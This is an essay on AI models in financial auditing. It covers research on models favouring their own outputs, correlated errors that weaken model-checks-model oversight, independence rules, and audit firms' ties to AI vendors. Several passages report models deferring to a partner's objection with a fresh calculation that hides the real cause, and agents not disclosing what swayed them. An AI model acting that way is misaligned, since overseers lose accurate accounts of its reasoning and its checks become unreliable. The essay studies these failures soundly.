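*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) describes an early experiment with news summaries. The researchers showed GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 pairs of unlabelled summaries of the same article, one written by the model being tested and the other by a different model or a person. They asked which summary was better and, separately, which one the model had written. They asked every question twice with the order reversed, because models often favour a text for its position. The models tended to prefer their own summaries, and GPT-4 identified its own 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

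Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. The better a model became at this, the more strongly it preferred them. This suggests that recognition causes the preference, although the researchers acknowledge that the correlation alone doesn't prove it.

Current models show the same bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba answer 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing which model wrote which. To separate bias from quality, the researchers compared the rank each answer received from the model that wrote it with its average rank from the other seven. If a model ranked its own answer second and the others ranked it fourth on average, the bias was two places.

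All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5, whose bias was 0.97 places, ranked its own answer above 99% of its competitors, but most of that was deserved, since its answers also came first in the combined rankings.

When the researchers revealed which model had written each answer, the average bias fell slightly, by 0.09 places. The models seem to respond more to something familiar in the text, such as its style or the kind of evidence it uses, than to the author's name. Removing the name of the client's model from a memo would therefore do little to reduce the bias. A client that knew which model its auditor used could even have that model write its memos to exploit the bias, though the experiment did not test whether this would work in an audit.

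A model may also prefer its own answer because that answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separated justified preferences from harmful ones and found that much of the self-preference in capable models was justified. Harmful self-preference persisted particularly when the model had itself done badly on the question, and stronger models showed more of it when they erred. Those cases matter most to an auditor because they are the ones where the draft needs correcting.

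Models can favor their own work even when the criteria are clear. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked twelve models whether computer programs met requirements that anyone could check by running the code. Eight of the twelve were significantly more likely to miss a failure in their own code than in code by unrelated models. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to miss a failure in its own code, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 1.8 times. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, at 97%, so its ratio compares mistakes that were rare overall.

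Favouritism may not fully explain GPT-5's result. If the model misunderstood a problem when it wrote the program, the same misunderstanding could cause it to miss the fault when it checked the program. Reasoning at length before judging might not help. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that it reduced harmful self-preference, but Pombal and colleagues found no such benefit in a separate test of whether answers followed instructions.

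### How many errors get past both models?

Suppose a client's records contain 1,000 errors. The model that prepares the accounts and the model that checks them would each miss 100 if given all 1,000. If the checker's misses are unrelated to the preparer's, it misses 10 of the 100 errors the preparer left, or 1% of the total. If it misses half of the errors the preparer left, 50 get past both models, or 5% of the total.

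The checker misses 10% of all errors in both cases, so testing each model separately would not reveal the difference. Even the worse check is useful, since it removes half of the remaining errors. The danger is that the firm expects 10 errors to remain, when 50 do, and cuts back its other work too much.

Researchers often describe this overlap with a correlation, which is 0 if the two models' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same items. When each model misses 10%, the share of errors that gets past both is:

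1% + (correlation × 9%)

The 1% is the overlap expected by chance, and the 9% is the rest of what the preparer missed. A correlation of about 0.44 gives the 5% in the example.

Two models that are both wrong may also give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even models that erred independently would be expected to agree more than 33% of the time.

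This kind of agreement could mislead an auditor who uses a model to form an independent expectation. If the client's model puts the allowance at £1.1 million and the firm's model puts it at £1.4 million, the auditor has a reason to investigate, even if both figures are wrong. If both models produce £1.1 million, the client's figure seems to be confirmed.

A model grading another model's answers is also likely to miss mistakes it would have made itself. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark the answers of 39 others as right or wrong without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a large Llama model's,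 even though the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%).

### Does another vendor's model solve the problem?

If the client's accounts come from one vendor's model, the firm could check them with another vendor's. This should reduce self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five models from different families lowered the bias, though some remained.

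Using a checker from a different vendor does much less to reduce shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same vendor agreed on wrong answers only about 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different vendors in their two multiple-choice datasets, after accounting for other features. More accurate models agreed more on wrong answers, even when they came from different vendors. Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

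*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the correlation directly in newer models, including three Gemini models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and five small open models. It asked each model to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs, then compared the model's choices with an answer key. The last column below applies the paper's correlations to the example in which each model misses 10% of errors.

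| Pair of models | Correlation of errors | Errors that would get past both |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors, for comparison | 0 | 1.0% |
| A leading model and a small open model | 0.07 | 1.6% |
| Two leading models from the same vendor | 0.40 | 4.6% |
| Two leading models from different vendors | 0.42 | 4.8% |

On these figures, switching to another vendor's leading model still leaves the rate far above 1%. The overlap was even greater among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. When one of them erred, another erred on the same pair 64% of the time, 7.7 times as often as expected by chance.

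The small open models were right only 66% of the time, which cancels nearly all the benefit of their low correlation. If the preparer misses 10% of errors and the checker misses 34%, about 4.4% get past both at a correlation of 0.07. The firm would gain almost nothing over using a leading model with a much higher correlation, and would probably have more false alarms to deal with.

These correlations were measured when both models in each pair were acting as judges, choosing between written answers rather than checking accounts. Some questions were hard for all the leading models, and adjusting for this lowered their average correlation to 0.28. But two models will both miss an error that is hard to spot, whatever the reason. Mistakes in the answer key could also inflate the correlation, because accurate models would all be marked wrong on the same questions.

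Other studies also find that the vendor's name is a poor guide to whether two models make the same errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a checker from a different family shared no fewer errors with the original judge than one from the same family. The most useful combination paired a model reluctant to reach a verdict with a more decisive one, though the study compared only a few combinations.

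A firm can't assume that two models which look independent on one task will be independent on another. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, while a cluster of other models averaged 0.90. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions and found a correlation of 0.74 between the errors of a Claude model and a Gemini model.

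A firm may be able to choose a checker by measuring how models differ. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared the writing of 38 models by compressing their answers together, since texts that share patterns take up less space. They then measured how much more often than chance pairs of models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. This excess was about half as large for the pairs whose writing differed most as for the most similar pairs. They did not test whether pairing models with dissimilar writing improves a review, so a firm would still need to try such pairs on accounting errors.

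### Two accountants from the same school

The ethics code treats reviewing one's own earlier work as a self-review threat. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that Arthur Andersen's consulting for Enron put it in a position to audit work it had helped design. *AI cannot audit itself, and the profession knows why*, an opinion piece in Accounting Today, traces the standard audit opinion to the 1929 crash, after which the public no longer trusted companies to vouch for their own accounts.

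An accountant who reviews their own work may be reluctant to admit a mistake and may repeat the assumption that caused it. A model has no reputation to protect, but self-preference, the tendency to favor its own output, can make it similarly lenient. It can also repeat the assumption behind a mistake, even in a new conversation, because the training that produced the assumption has not changed.

Accountants who learned from the same teachers and textbooks may also think alike, yet the profession lets them audit each other's work. This is a good reason not to require that a checker's errors be completely unrelated to the preparer's. But the overlap between models may be much larger. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas earlier research typically found 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Those models are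 now old and the human forecasters had not trained together, so a fairer test would give the same accounts to current models and to accountants with similar training.

The comparison with classmates also fits two vendors' models better than two copies of one model. Classmates go on to work for different clients and learn from different mistakes, whereas two copies of a model are more like one accountant who has forgotten writing the draft. Hossain and colleagues trained two versions of a small Qwen model that differed only in the random element of training, though they did not test identical copies. The two versions' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 among different models in the same group.

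A model's blind spot can also affect far more audits than an accountant's. Suppose a widely used model misreads a common clause that lets customers delay payment. Two former classmates might misread the clause at one wholesaler, but the model could misread it at every wholesaler whose accounts it prepares or checks. An auditor who compared one wholesaler's allowance for bad debts with its competitors' would see nothing unusual, because their allowances would be too low as well.

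A shared blind spot matters less if the firm gives its model evidence that the client's model never had, such as February's bank receipts. If those receipts include the £1.5 million, the auditor no longer needs either model's assessment of the customer's financing.

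## How would existing independence rules classify these influences?

A model's assessment of the wholesaler's allowance can favour the managers because of the vendor's training, the client's old files, the client's answers to alerts, a remark from the engagement partner, or a blind spot it shares with the model that drafted the figure. Regulators wrote the independence rules for people and the firms that employ them, without these influences in mind. The two most important sets of rules are IESBA's international code and Rule 2-01, which the SEC applies to the auditors of companies it regulates.

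### Whom the rules bind

The core of Rule 2-01, *Qualifications of accountants* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021), is the general standard in paragraph (b). The SEC will not recognise an accountant as independent of a client if the accountant is not "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment" on every issue in the audit. It will also refuse if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the accountant lacks this capacity. The first test concerns independence of mind, and the second concerns independence in appearance.

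The SEC's independence rule defines "accountant" to include only accounting firms and the individual accountants who work on the audit. A model is neither, so the standard does not apply to it. The SEC can only ask whether a firm that relies on a model is still capable of impartial judgment.

That question is broad. Later paragraphs of the rule apply the standard to particular matters such as shareholdings, employment and business relationships, but the SEC states in the introduction that it could not foresee every circumstance that raises concern, so the general standard covers the rest. Munter (2022), then the SEC's acting chief accountant, stressed that the SEC considers "all relevant circumstances", including every relationship between the accountant and the client. When the SEC last amended the rule, it left the general standard as it was. In a 2021 alert defending the amendments against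 the charge that they weakened independence, the Center for Audit Quality, a US group that represents audit firms, called the standard a lens for viewing all services and relationships (CAQ, 2021).

IESBA's code likewise addresses professional accountants and their firms. It defines the engagement team as the partners, staff and other individuals who carry out audit procedures. A junior auditor who tests the wholesaler's loss rates may not own shares in the wholesaler or be married to its finance director, but these rules don't apply to anyone if the firm gives the task to a model instead.

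### Tool, expert or colleague?

A model might fall under three paragraphs of the code. R320.11 covers the output of technology, R320.10 covers the work of experts, and R113.2 requires accountants to make sure that people who work under their authority have suitable training and supervision.

By its wording, R320.11 is the right place. An accountant who intends to use a technology's output must determine whether the use is "appropriate for the intended purpose". The code lists eight factors to consider:

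- what the technology will do
- how far the accountant will rely on it
- whether the accountant, or an available expert, can understand and explain it
- whether anyone has tested it for that purpose
- past experience with it
- the firm's oversight of its design, operation and updates
- controls over its use, including who has access
- the quality of its inputs, including decisions people make while using it

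None of the eight addresses what the technology's maker stands to gain. This omission matters little for a spreadsheet, which adds up overdue invoices the same way no matter who sold it, but it matters more when a model judges whether a late-paying customer's new financing is real.

An outside expert is a closer comparison for that kind of work. Under the code, accountants who use an expert must consider the expert's reputation and whether the expert is subject to professional and ethics standards. A property valuer who always agreed with whoever hired them could lose their licence. No professional body licenses AI models. Asking a model about its own biases would not help much either, because the agents Betley and colleagues tested never told users that a name had influenced their choices.

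Even if the model were treated as a colleague, most of the personal rules would not apply, because a model has no shares or spouse. The rules on long association do have a rough counterpart in a model that keeps notes on a client for years. Section 522 has a rough counterpart too. It bars from the audit team anyone who, during the period under audit, held a job at the client with significant influence over its accounting records, so a person who drafted the wholesaler's allowance in January could not audit it in February.

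The same model could work for both a client and its auditor, but it would differ from a client employee who joins the audit firm. The employee brings loyalties and private knowledge from the old job, whereas a model that the firm runs separately brings only its training. The rule for former employees would therefore guard against a loyalty the model lacks and would not address its training.

### What IESBA changed in 2023

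IESBA (2023) issued its technology revisions on April 11, 2023, four weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. South Africa's Independent Regulatory Board for Auditors (IRBA) adopted nearly the same text in its *Technology-related Revisions* (2023), replacing "professional accountant" with "registered auditor". In both versions, paragraphs whose numbers begin with R are requirements. Those whose numbers contain an A are application material, which explains the requirements and gives examples but imposes no duties. R320.11 is therefore binding, and the eight factors are guidance on how to comply with it.

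**Relying on technology.** Paragraph 300.6 A2 lists three self-interest threats that technology can create: the data may be insufficient, the technology may not suit the purpose, or the accountant may lack the expertise to use and explain it. These look more like risks of error than conflicts of interest. The self-interest label makes some sense if using the technology saves the firm money, because the firm then has a reason to overlook the technology's faults. The paragraph also lists a self-review threat, which arises when the technology was developed using the accountant's or the firm's own knowledge, expertise or judgment.

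To judge how serious a threat is, a firm can consider its own controls, its staff training, and any third-party assessment of the technology (300.7 A6). It must also reassess threats when the facts change. The code's examples of such changes include a merger between firms but not a software update, though the general wording would cover a vendor replacing the model between January and February.

Two other paragraphs apply to AI without mentioning it. Under 120.5 A2, accountants might consider whether information or its source "might be influenced by bias or self-interest". R112.1, the principle of objectivity, prohibits accountants from letting undue reliance on technology compromise their judgment.

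**Using a client's data.** A firm may not use confidential information for its own advantage without a legal right or the client's permission. Paragraph 114.3 A3 applies this rule to developing technology, so a firm that wants to fine-tune a model on the wholesaler's files should expect to need the wholesaler's permission. The firm might tell the client what information it will use and why, who will do the work, and whether anyone could identify the client from the result.

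**Licensing technology to clients.** Changes to Sections 520 and 600 cover firms that sell or license technology. If the technology performs a service for an audit client, the firm may have to treat the licence as if its own staff provided the service. If the firm licensed the wholesaler a tool that sorts debts by age and proposes a loss rate for each group, it would be auditing an allowance based partly on its own judgment. The code would probably forbid this for a listed client.

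Under R400.20, a firm must not assume a management responsibility for an audit client, such as authorising transactions, taking responsibility for the financial statements, or designing or maintaining internal controls. In the revised text, these responsibilities also include decisions about technological resources. If the wholesaler's credit manager reviews the licensed tool's loss rates and can explain why she accepted them, management is still making the decision. If the tool posts the allowance straight to the ledger and nobody at the wholesaler understands it, the firm has in effect set the figure it will audit.

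The independence provisions apply to audits of periods beginning on or after December 15, 2024, and the other provisions took effect on that date. For a company with a calendar financial year, the first audit under the new independence provisions was therefore the audit of 2025.

### Five influences, classified

IESBA has not published a classification of the influences described in earlier sections. The classifications below are inferences from the wording of its code, and some fit poorly.

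| Influence | Nearest threat | Provision that reaches it | What is left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor trains the model to please users | Self-interest | R320.11, on fitness for purpose; 120.5 A2, on biased or self-interested sources | The vendor has no duty under the code to test for this tendency or disclose it |
| The firm fine-tunes the model on the client's past files | Self-review, with some familiarity | 300.6 A2, on technology built with the firm's judgment; 114.3 A3, on consent | Errors that earlier auditors missed; the client's power to choose which files it releases |
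| The client's staff shape the alert settings | Familiarity | R320.11, with its factors on access, inputs and users' decisions | No specific duty to check entries the tool has stopped flagging |
| The model defers to the engagement partner | Intimidation | R112.1, on the partner's own objectivity; Section 270, on pressure between people | Pressure on a model, especially from a partner who means well |
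| The same model prepares and checks the accounts | Self-review | Sections 520 and 600, if the firm supplied the client's model | A client that buys the same model directly from the vendor |

Existing rules cover the client's influence on alerts better than the other four influences. The staff's mistaken dismissals in the invented ledger are the kind of user decision that the factors under R320.11 describe. A firm that fed those dismissals into the tool unchecked would find it hard to argue that it had determined the tool was fit for its purpose.

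The code also covers fine-tuning on client files, but its consent provision lets the client influence what the model learns. Suppose the firm asks to use five years of audit papers and the client agrees to four, withholding the year in which the auditors insisted on a correction. Even if the client has an ordinary reason, such as a customer's privacy, the model will learn only from files in which the auditors never insisted on one. The provision protects the client's confidentiality but somewhat weakens the auditor's independence, so the firm may do better not to train on that client's files at all.

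How the rules treat the vendor's influence depends on how broadly one reads "source" in 120.5 A2. If a memo's only sources are the documents behind it, the accountant need only ask about the client. If the model is also a source, the accountant should also ask what its maker gains from agreeable answers. The second reading better fits the paragraph's purpose. But the paragraph is application material, and the FRC has found that firms usually cannot obtain the training data that would help answer the question about the maker.

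The code covers a model's deference to the partner least well. IESBA recognises that pressure can come from within a firm. In one of its examples, an engagement partner presses a colleague to misreport the hours spent on a client, and the code refers the colleague to Section 270. That section forbids accountants from putting pressure on other individuals that would lead them to breach the profession's principles. A model is not an individual and has no professional principles to breach, so a partner does not violate Section 270 by telling it that its estimate is too high.

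The partner's own duty of objectivity still applies. A partner who repeats the question until the model produces £1.1 million, then cites that answer as support, has broken it. The case is harder when a partner honestly thinks £1.7 million is too high, says so once, and receives a lower figure with a new calculation, because the partner may not realise that the remark caused the change. The code lists confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to information that supports an existing belief, among the biases accountants should watch for (120.12 A2). But this warning is of limited use when the apparent confirmation comes from a system the firm bought for its objectivity.

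When the auditor and the client use the same model, whether the code recognises a self-review threat depends on who sold the model to the client, because self-review under the code covers only the firm's own earlier work. If the firm licensed the model to the wholesaler, the code applies and may forbid the arrangement. If the wholesaler bought a subscription from the vendor, there is no self-review threat under the code because nobody in the firm made the earlier judgment. The risk that the model overlooks the lender's right to withdraw in March is the same in both cases.

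Rule 2-01 leads to a similar result. One of the first things the SEC considers is whether a service or relationship puts accountants in the position of auditing their own work. A model the client bought for itself is not the accountant's work, though the SEC could still examine the firm's reliance on it under the general standard.

### What regulators said in 2026

None of the main regulators has proposed a specific independence test for models. IESBA describes its approach as having three parts: the revised code, a permanent group of experts who follow new technology, and practical guidance.

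The FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI, published on March 30, treats a vendor's secrecy mainly as a reason for the firm to do more testing. In the terms of IESBA's code, this is a question of whether the technology suits its purpose. Such testing would catch a model that often misreads contracts, but it would miss one that changes its answer when a partner objects, unless the firm included such objections in the test.

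In the United States, the PCAOB's new quality control standard, QC 1000, takes effect on December 15, 2026. It requires firms to identify what could go wrong in their audits, respond to those risks and monitor whether the responses work. It covers both independence and the technology a firm uses, so a firm could record deference to partners as a risk and design a control for it, but only if it recognises the risk first. *PCAOB's Logothetis* (Hood, 2026) reports that the PCAOB's chair, Jim Logothetis, expects AI to strengthen accounting but thinks it can do only part of an auditor's job.

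A new US independence rule would more likely come from the SEC than from the PCAOB. In May, the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said that the SEC was responsible for these rules and that the PCAOB did not need its own, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026). The AICPA, whose ethics code covers US accountants more widely, was considering in August how technology and private equity investment affect independence. *AICPA weighs PE and tech impact on audit independence* (Cohn, 2026) reported a complaint that the AICPA should hear more from technology companies.

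On December 3, Hohl published *Responsible Use of Super Intelligence in Financial Reporting: The Guiding Principles Still Hold*. Its opening, carried by Targeted News Service, describes AI moving from experiments to widespread use. A Chinese news report, 观点新媒体's *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026), summarises the rest. According to that summary, managers remain responsible for accurate accounts and effective internal controls, and cannot pass that responsibility to a technology vendor. People should review more of a system's work until the company has enough evidence that it is reliable. The company may later stop checking every output in real time, but it must keep supervising the system's design, use and results. Hohl regards excessive reliance on AI as a failure of human accountability.

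The statement concerns companies that prepare accounts, not their auditors. It makes clear who is responsible for the wholesaler's £1.1 million figure if a model produced it, but does not address whether an auditor who checks that figure with the same model is independent.

### Are principles enough?

People who oppose changing the rules can argue that the existing principles already cover many of these influences. The general standard allows the SEC to consider any relevant circumstance, and IESBA's principle of objectivity already refers to undue reliance on technology. Both can be applied without defining what a model is. The firm is also responsible for every judgment it adopts, so if a sycophantic model distorts the audit of the wholesaler, the firm cannot excuse itself by blaming the vendor.

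Regulators also worry that detailed rules would soon be out of date. Thomson Reuters' *SEC staff eye AI reminders not prescriptive rules for financial reporting* (2026) reports that Michal Dusza, a deputy chief accountant at the SEC, said in June that the pace of change would make prescriptive rules on AI in financial reporting hard to write. It describes a preference among SEC staff for reminders about existing duties. A PCAOB speaker warned an advisory group that outdated standards could become "anchors rather than engines for audit quality" (PCAOB, 2025).

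Suppose a regulator had decided in 2023 that a model may contribute to an estimate only if it explains its reasoning in writing. Firms would have complied easily and produced a lot of documentation, but it might have created some false confidence, because a written explanation can omit what influenced the estimate. In Wang's 2026 experiment, models that changed their estimates after a partner's challenge usually gave a new calculation and did not mention the partner.

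The case for a new rule begins with a difference in what the SEC and IESBA tests assume a hypothetical outsider knows. The SEC's reasonable investor knows all the relevant facts, while IESBA's informed third party weighs only the facts that the accountant "knows, or could reasonably be expected to know" (120.5 A9). Suppose the firm's model moves 20 points towards the managers' figure when a partner objects, or £120,000 for the wholesaler, and the firm has never tested for this. The SEC's investor would know about the shift, but IESBA's third party would know only if the firm could reasonably be expected to have found it.

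A firm might therefore seem better off under the code if it does not look for these influences. IESBA could reply that accountants must have an inquiring mind, and that published experiments have made ignorance harder to defend. That reply works for a well-known model but is weaker for one the firm has fine-tuned, because no outsider can test it.

The general standard has the better test but a blunt penalty. If the SEC concludes that a firm was not independent, the client's accounts no longer count as properly audited, and another firm may have to repeat the work. Regulators may reasonably hesitate to impose this on a company and its shareholders because of a tendency in one of the auditor's tools. A reasonable investor might also decide that the firm as a whole was still impartial if experienced people had checked the model's estimate against February's bank receipts.

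For human auditors, regulators supplement principles with specific rules on matters that an inspector can check, including shareholdings and fees. An inspector could also check some influences on models, such as whose answers the firm used to retrain its alerts, or whether it licensed the client's model. A model's general tendency to please users does not appear in any such record.

Christina Ho, a PCAOB board member, took a position between these two in November 2025. She said that the regulator had fallen behind on technology, but she asked for "clear principle-based guidance" on validating models, documenting their use and controlling quality, rather than a detailed code (Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025)). Such guidance would help a firm that wants to do the right thing but does not know what to test, though it would do less about firms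 that prefer not to know or vendors that decline to answer questions.

The existing principles are adequate for deciding who is responsible, but they are weakest where they don't require anyone to find out whether an influence exists. A short rule could address that weakness without describing any particular technology, so a new kind of model would not make it obsolete. It could, for example, require a firm to obtain evidence of how a model responds to unsupported objections before using the model to judge an estimate, and let the firm choose the test. An inspector could then ask for the evidence.

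Such a rule would not reveal that the wholesaler's managers use the same model as their auditor. The firm can already learn this by asking them, and the AICPA's October guidance advises auditors to find out early how much a company relies on AI. But R320.11 requires the firm to assess only the technology whose output it intends to use, so a firm can comply with that paragraph without asking which model produced the £1.1 million.

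## What if the AI vendor is also the auditor's client?

AI vendors need their own accounts audited. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, described Anthropic in November as a public company worth $1 trillion, so a large number of investors now rely on its auditor's opinion. If that auditor also buys Anthropic's models or helps to sell them, it has a commercial tie to its own client. The vendor has no particular stake in the wholesaler's bad debts, but it does have a stake in its own audit. If the auditor uses the vendor's models for that audit, the vendor also shapes the tool that checks its accounts, like the fish merchant who owned the cod and calibrated the thermometer.

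### Buying from a client and selling with one

Paragraph (c)(3) of Rule 2-01, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, bars an audit firm from having any "direct or material indirect business relationship" with a company it audits. A direct relationship is one between the firm and the client, and it is banned however little money is involved. An indirect relationship involves a third party, such as a company that does business with both, and is banned only if it is material. The same limits apply to relationships with the client's directors and officers, and with owners who have significant influence over it.

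The paragraph has two exceptions. A firm may provide professional services to the client, within limits set elsewhere in the rule, and it may be "a consumer in the ordinary course of business". Without the second exception, an electricity company's auditor could not buy power from its client. The exception fairly easily covers a firm that buys a model for its own staff on the terms any customer of its size would get, but a firm that sells the model alongside its maker is no longer just a consumer.

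The SEC's *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence* (2017), a set of questions and answers from its accounting staff, lists relationships that may impair independence, including joint ventures and an accountant's sale of anything other than professional services. It also quotes a 1989 letter to Arthur Andersen, in which the SEC wrote that a profit-sharing venture creates a "unity of interest" between auditor and client. In the SEC's view, this impairs independence even if the audit was objective.

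Regulators have enforced the ban against a large firm. EY audited the software company PeopleSoft in the 1990s while selling software with the company and advising its customers. The case ended with EY barred from taking new listed audit clients for six months.

### One vendor, four arrangements

Suppose a firm audits Vela, an invented AI vendor, and also wants to do business with it.

**The firm buys licences.** It pays $600 a year for each of 50,000 employees, or $30 million, which is Vela's normal price for an order of that size. The consumer exception should cover this, but Vela could not promise to cover the firm's losses if an auditor carelessly relied on a wrong answer from the model. According to the SEC staff, a firm is not independent if its client agrees to protect it from liability for the firm's own negligence.

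Paying in advance could also compromise the firm's independence. If the firm prepays for three years, it has $90 million at risk if Vela fails, and as auditor it must judge whether Vela can stay in business. The SEC staff raise a similar concern about audit fees that a client has long left unpaid, because the auditor may then appear to have a direct interest in the client's results. They do not discuss prepaid software, so the comparison is an inference.

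**The firm sells the model with Vela.** Its consultants recommend the model to other companies, and Vela pays the firm 10% of what those companies spend. If they spend $200 million, the firm earns $20 million. It must then audit Vela's revenue, including the $200 million from sales it helped to make, and decide how much belongs in the current year. The rule forbids this arrangement even if $20 million is a tiny part of the firm's income, because the relationship is direct. Dropping the commission might not be enough, since the objection in the 1989 letter covers the relationship itself as well as the revenue.

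**The firm advises Vela's customers.** Companies that have already bought Vela's model hire and pay the firm to install it. Vela pays the firm nothing, and the two do no joint marketing. This looks like an ordinary professional service and is probably allowed. But the firm still earns more if Vela's model is popular, so this differs from a sales alliance partly in degree.

**The firm sells something that contains the model.** It markets payroll software with a company it does not audit, and that company builds Vela's model into the product. Vela receives $4 million of the $50 million in joint sales. The Dig's *Auditor independence* reports that Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, told the Wall Street Journal in December 2025 that the rules become complex in this kind of case. Paragraph (c)(3) gives no percentage at which an indirect relationship becomes material, and the $4 million may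 be too small to matter. A software company that used another vendor's model could also switch to Vela's without telling the firm, which would then unknowingly have an indirect relationship with its client.

A separate restriction applies if Vela uses the firm's software. The SEC staff allow a firm to sell an audit client software for preparing tax returns if the client's audit committee approves, but not a module that calculates the tax figures in the client's financial statements. The firm would break this rule by licensing Vela an AI tool that calculates those figures, whether the tool was built on Vela's model or another company's.

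### Who audits the AI vendors?

The four largest accounting networks, known as the Big Four, are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. They audit most very large companies. All four also have commercial ties to AI vendors, and public records document those ties more clearly than some of the audits.

| Vendor | Auditor | Other ties to Big Four firms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Deloitte | EY uses Microsoft's Copilot on a large scale |
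| Google (Alphabet) | EY | Deloitte, KPMG and PwC have alliances with Google's cloud business |
| OpenAI | A Big Four firm, reportedly Deloitte | KPMG has an alliance, PwC resells ChatGPT, and Deloitte advises OpenAI's customers |
| Anthropic | EY, but only by inference | Deloitte, KPMG and PwC have announced deals |

Microsoft and Alphabet name their auditors in their annual reports. In November 2025, OpenAI declined to tell the Financial Times who audited it, though a person close to the company said it used a Big Four firm, according to Slashdot's *Who is OpenAI's Auditor?*. The Financial Times reportedly later named Deloitte, but that remains unconfirmed. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, cited OpenAI's audited accounts in reporting that the company lost about $38.5 billion in 2025.

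The alliances are consistent with the report about Deloitte but don't prove it. KPMG says it is working inside OpenAI's environment as a first test customer and placing senior engineers alongside OpenAI's teams. *KPMG and OpenAI bet the future of software is 'headless'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) covered the partnership in July. PwC announced in 2024 that it would be the first reseller of OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise. Neither firm could easily do these things for an audit client. Deloitte describes its OpenAI practice more cautiously, as consulting that helps organisations use their "existing OpenAI technology solutions", which is close to the third arrangement with Vela.

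Deloitte would have a reason for such caution even if another firm audited OpenAI. Rule 2-01 also requires an auditor to be independent of its client's affiliates, which include any company over which the client has significant influence, unless that company is immaterial to the client. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after a reorganisation in October 2025, so Deloitte, as Microsoft's auditor, probably has to treat OpenAI much like a client.

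The evidence on who audits Anthropic is weaker. Francine McKenna, a former auditor and consultant who writes The Dig, inferred in its *An auditor independence preview and several other silly SEC and DOJ proposals* (2026) that EY was the likely auditor, because Deloitte, PwC and KPMG had all announced deals with Anthropic. Fortune (2026) described KPMG's deal in May as a global alliance that would put Claude into the platform its 276,000 people use to advise companies and prepare their taxes. EY has instead concentrated on Microsoft, with a Copilot programme worth more than $1 billion, according to Rework (2026).

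Elimination works only if every one of those deals breaks the rule, and a firm that only bought Claude for its staff would still be eligible. A US company must include a signed audit report when it registers shares for sale, and that report is much better evidence. Readers can check McKenna's inference in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26.

A vendor's investors can also complicate auditor independence. According to the registration statement, Anthropic's Class N shares belong mainly to strategic business partners and carry almost no votes. The ban extends to owners with significant influence, so a firm that audits Anthropic and has an alliance with one of those partners must decide whether the partner has such influence despite its lack of votes, for instance as a major supplier. Before 2020, the rule referred to "substantial stockholders" instead.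 Vedder Price's *SEC Eases Auditor Independence Rules* (2020) explains that the new wording narrowed the ban.

Consultancies that don't perform audits can avoid these questions. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI formed alliances with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture and Capgemini in February 2026 to promote its AI agents. The Big Four firms compete with these consultancies for consulting work, so they are under pressure to offer similar partnerships.

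### Too few auditors to choose from

If three of the Big Four have sales alliances with a vendor, only the fourth can audit it. Ending an alliance doesn't fix this quickly, because the SEC staff say that a firm must be independent in each period its audit report covers. A firm that ended an alliance in June could not normally audit the vendor for that calendar year. A vendor with no other Big Four firm to turn to has less power to threaten its auditor with dismissal, which may help independence, but it also has no good way to replace an auditor that does poor work.

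Hohl cites auditor choice as one reason for reviewing the independence rules. *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* (Ho, 2026) reports that, at a conference on June 4, 2026, he described meeting a company's chairman and an audit committee member, who said that independence restrictions left the company without a choice of auditor. Large multinationals need a firm that can work in many countries, which in practice limits them to the biggest networks. Hohl also wants to know whether older rules still work now that private equity funds invest in accounting firms, and both firms and companies use AI. He rejected claims that the SEC was trying to weaken its standards, saying that "nothing could be further from the truth".

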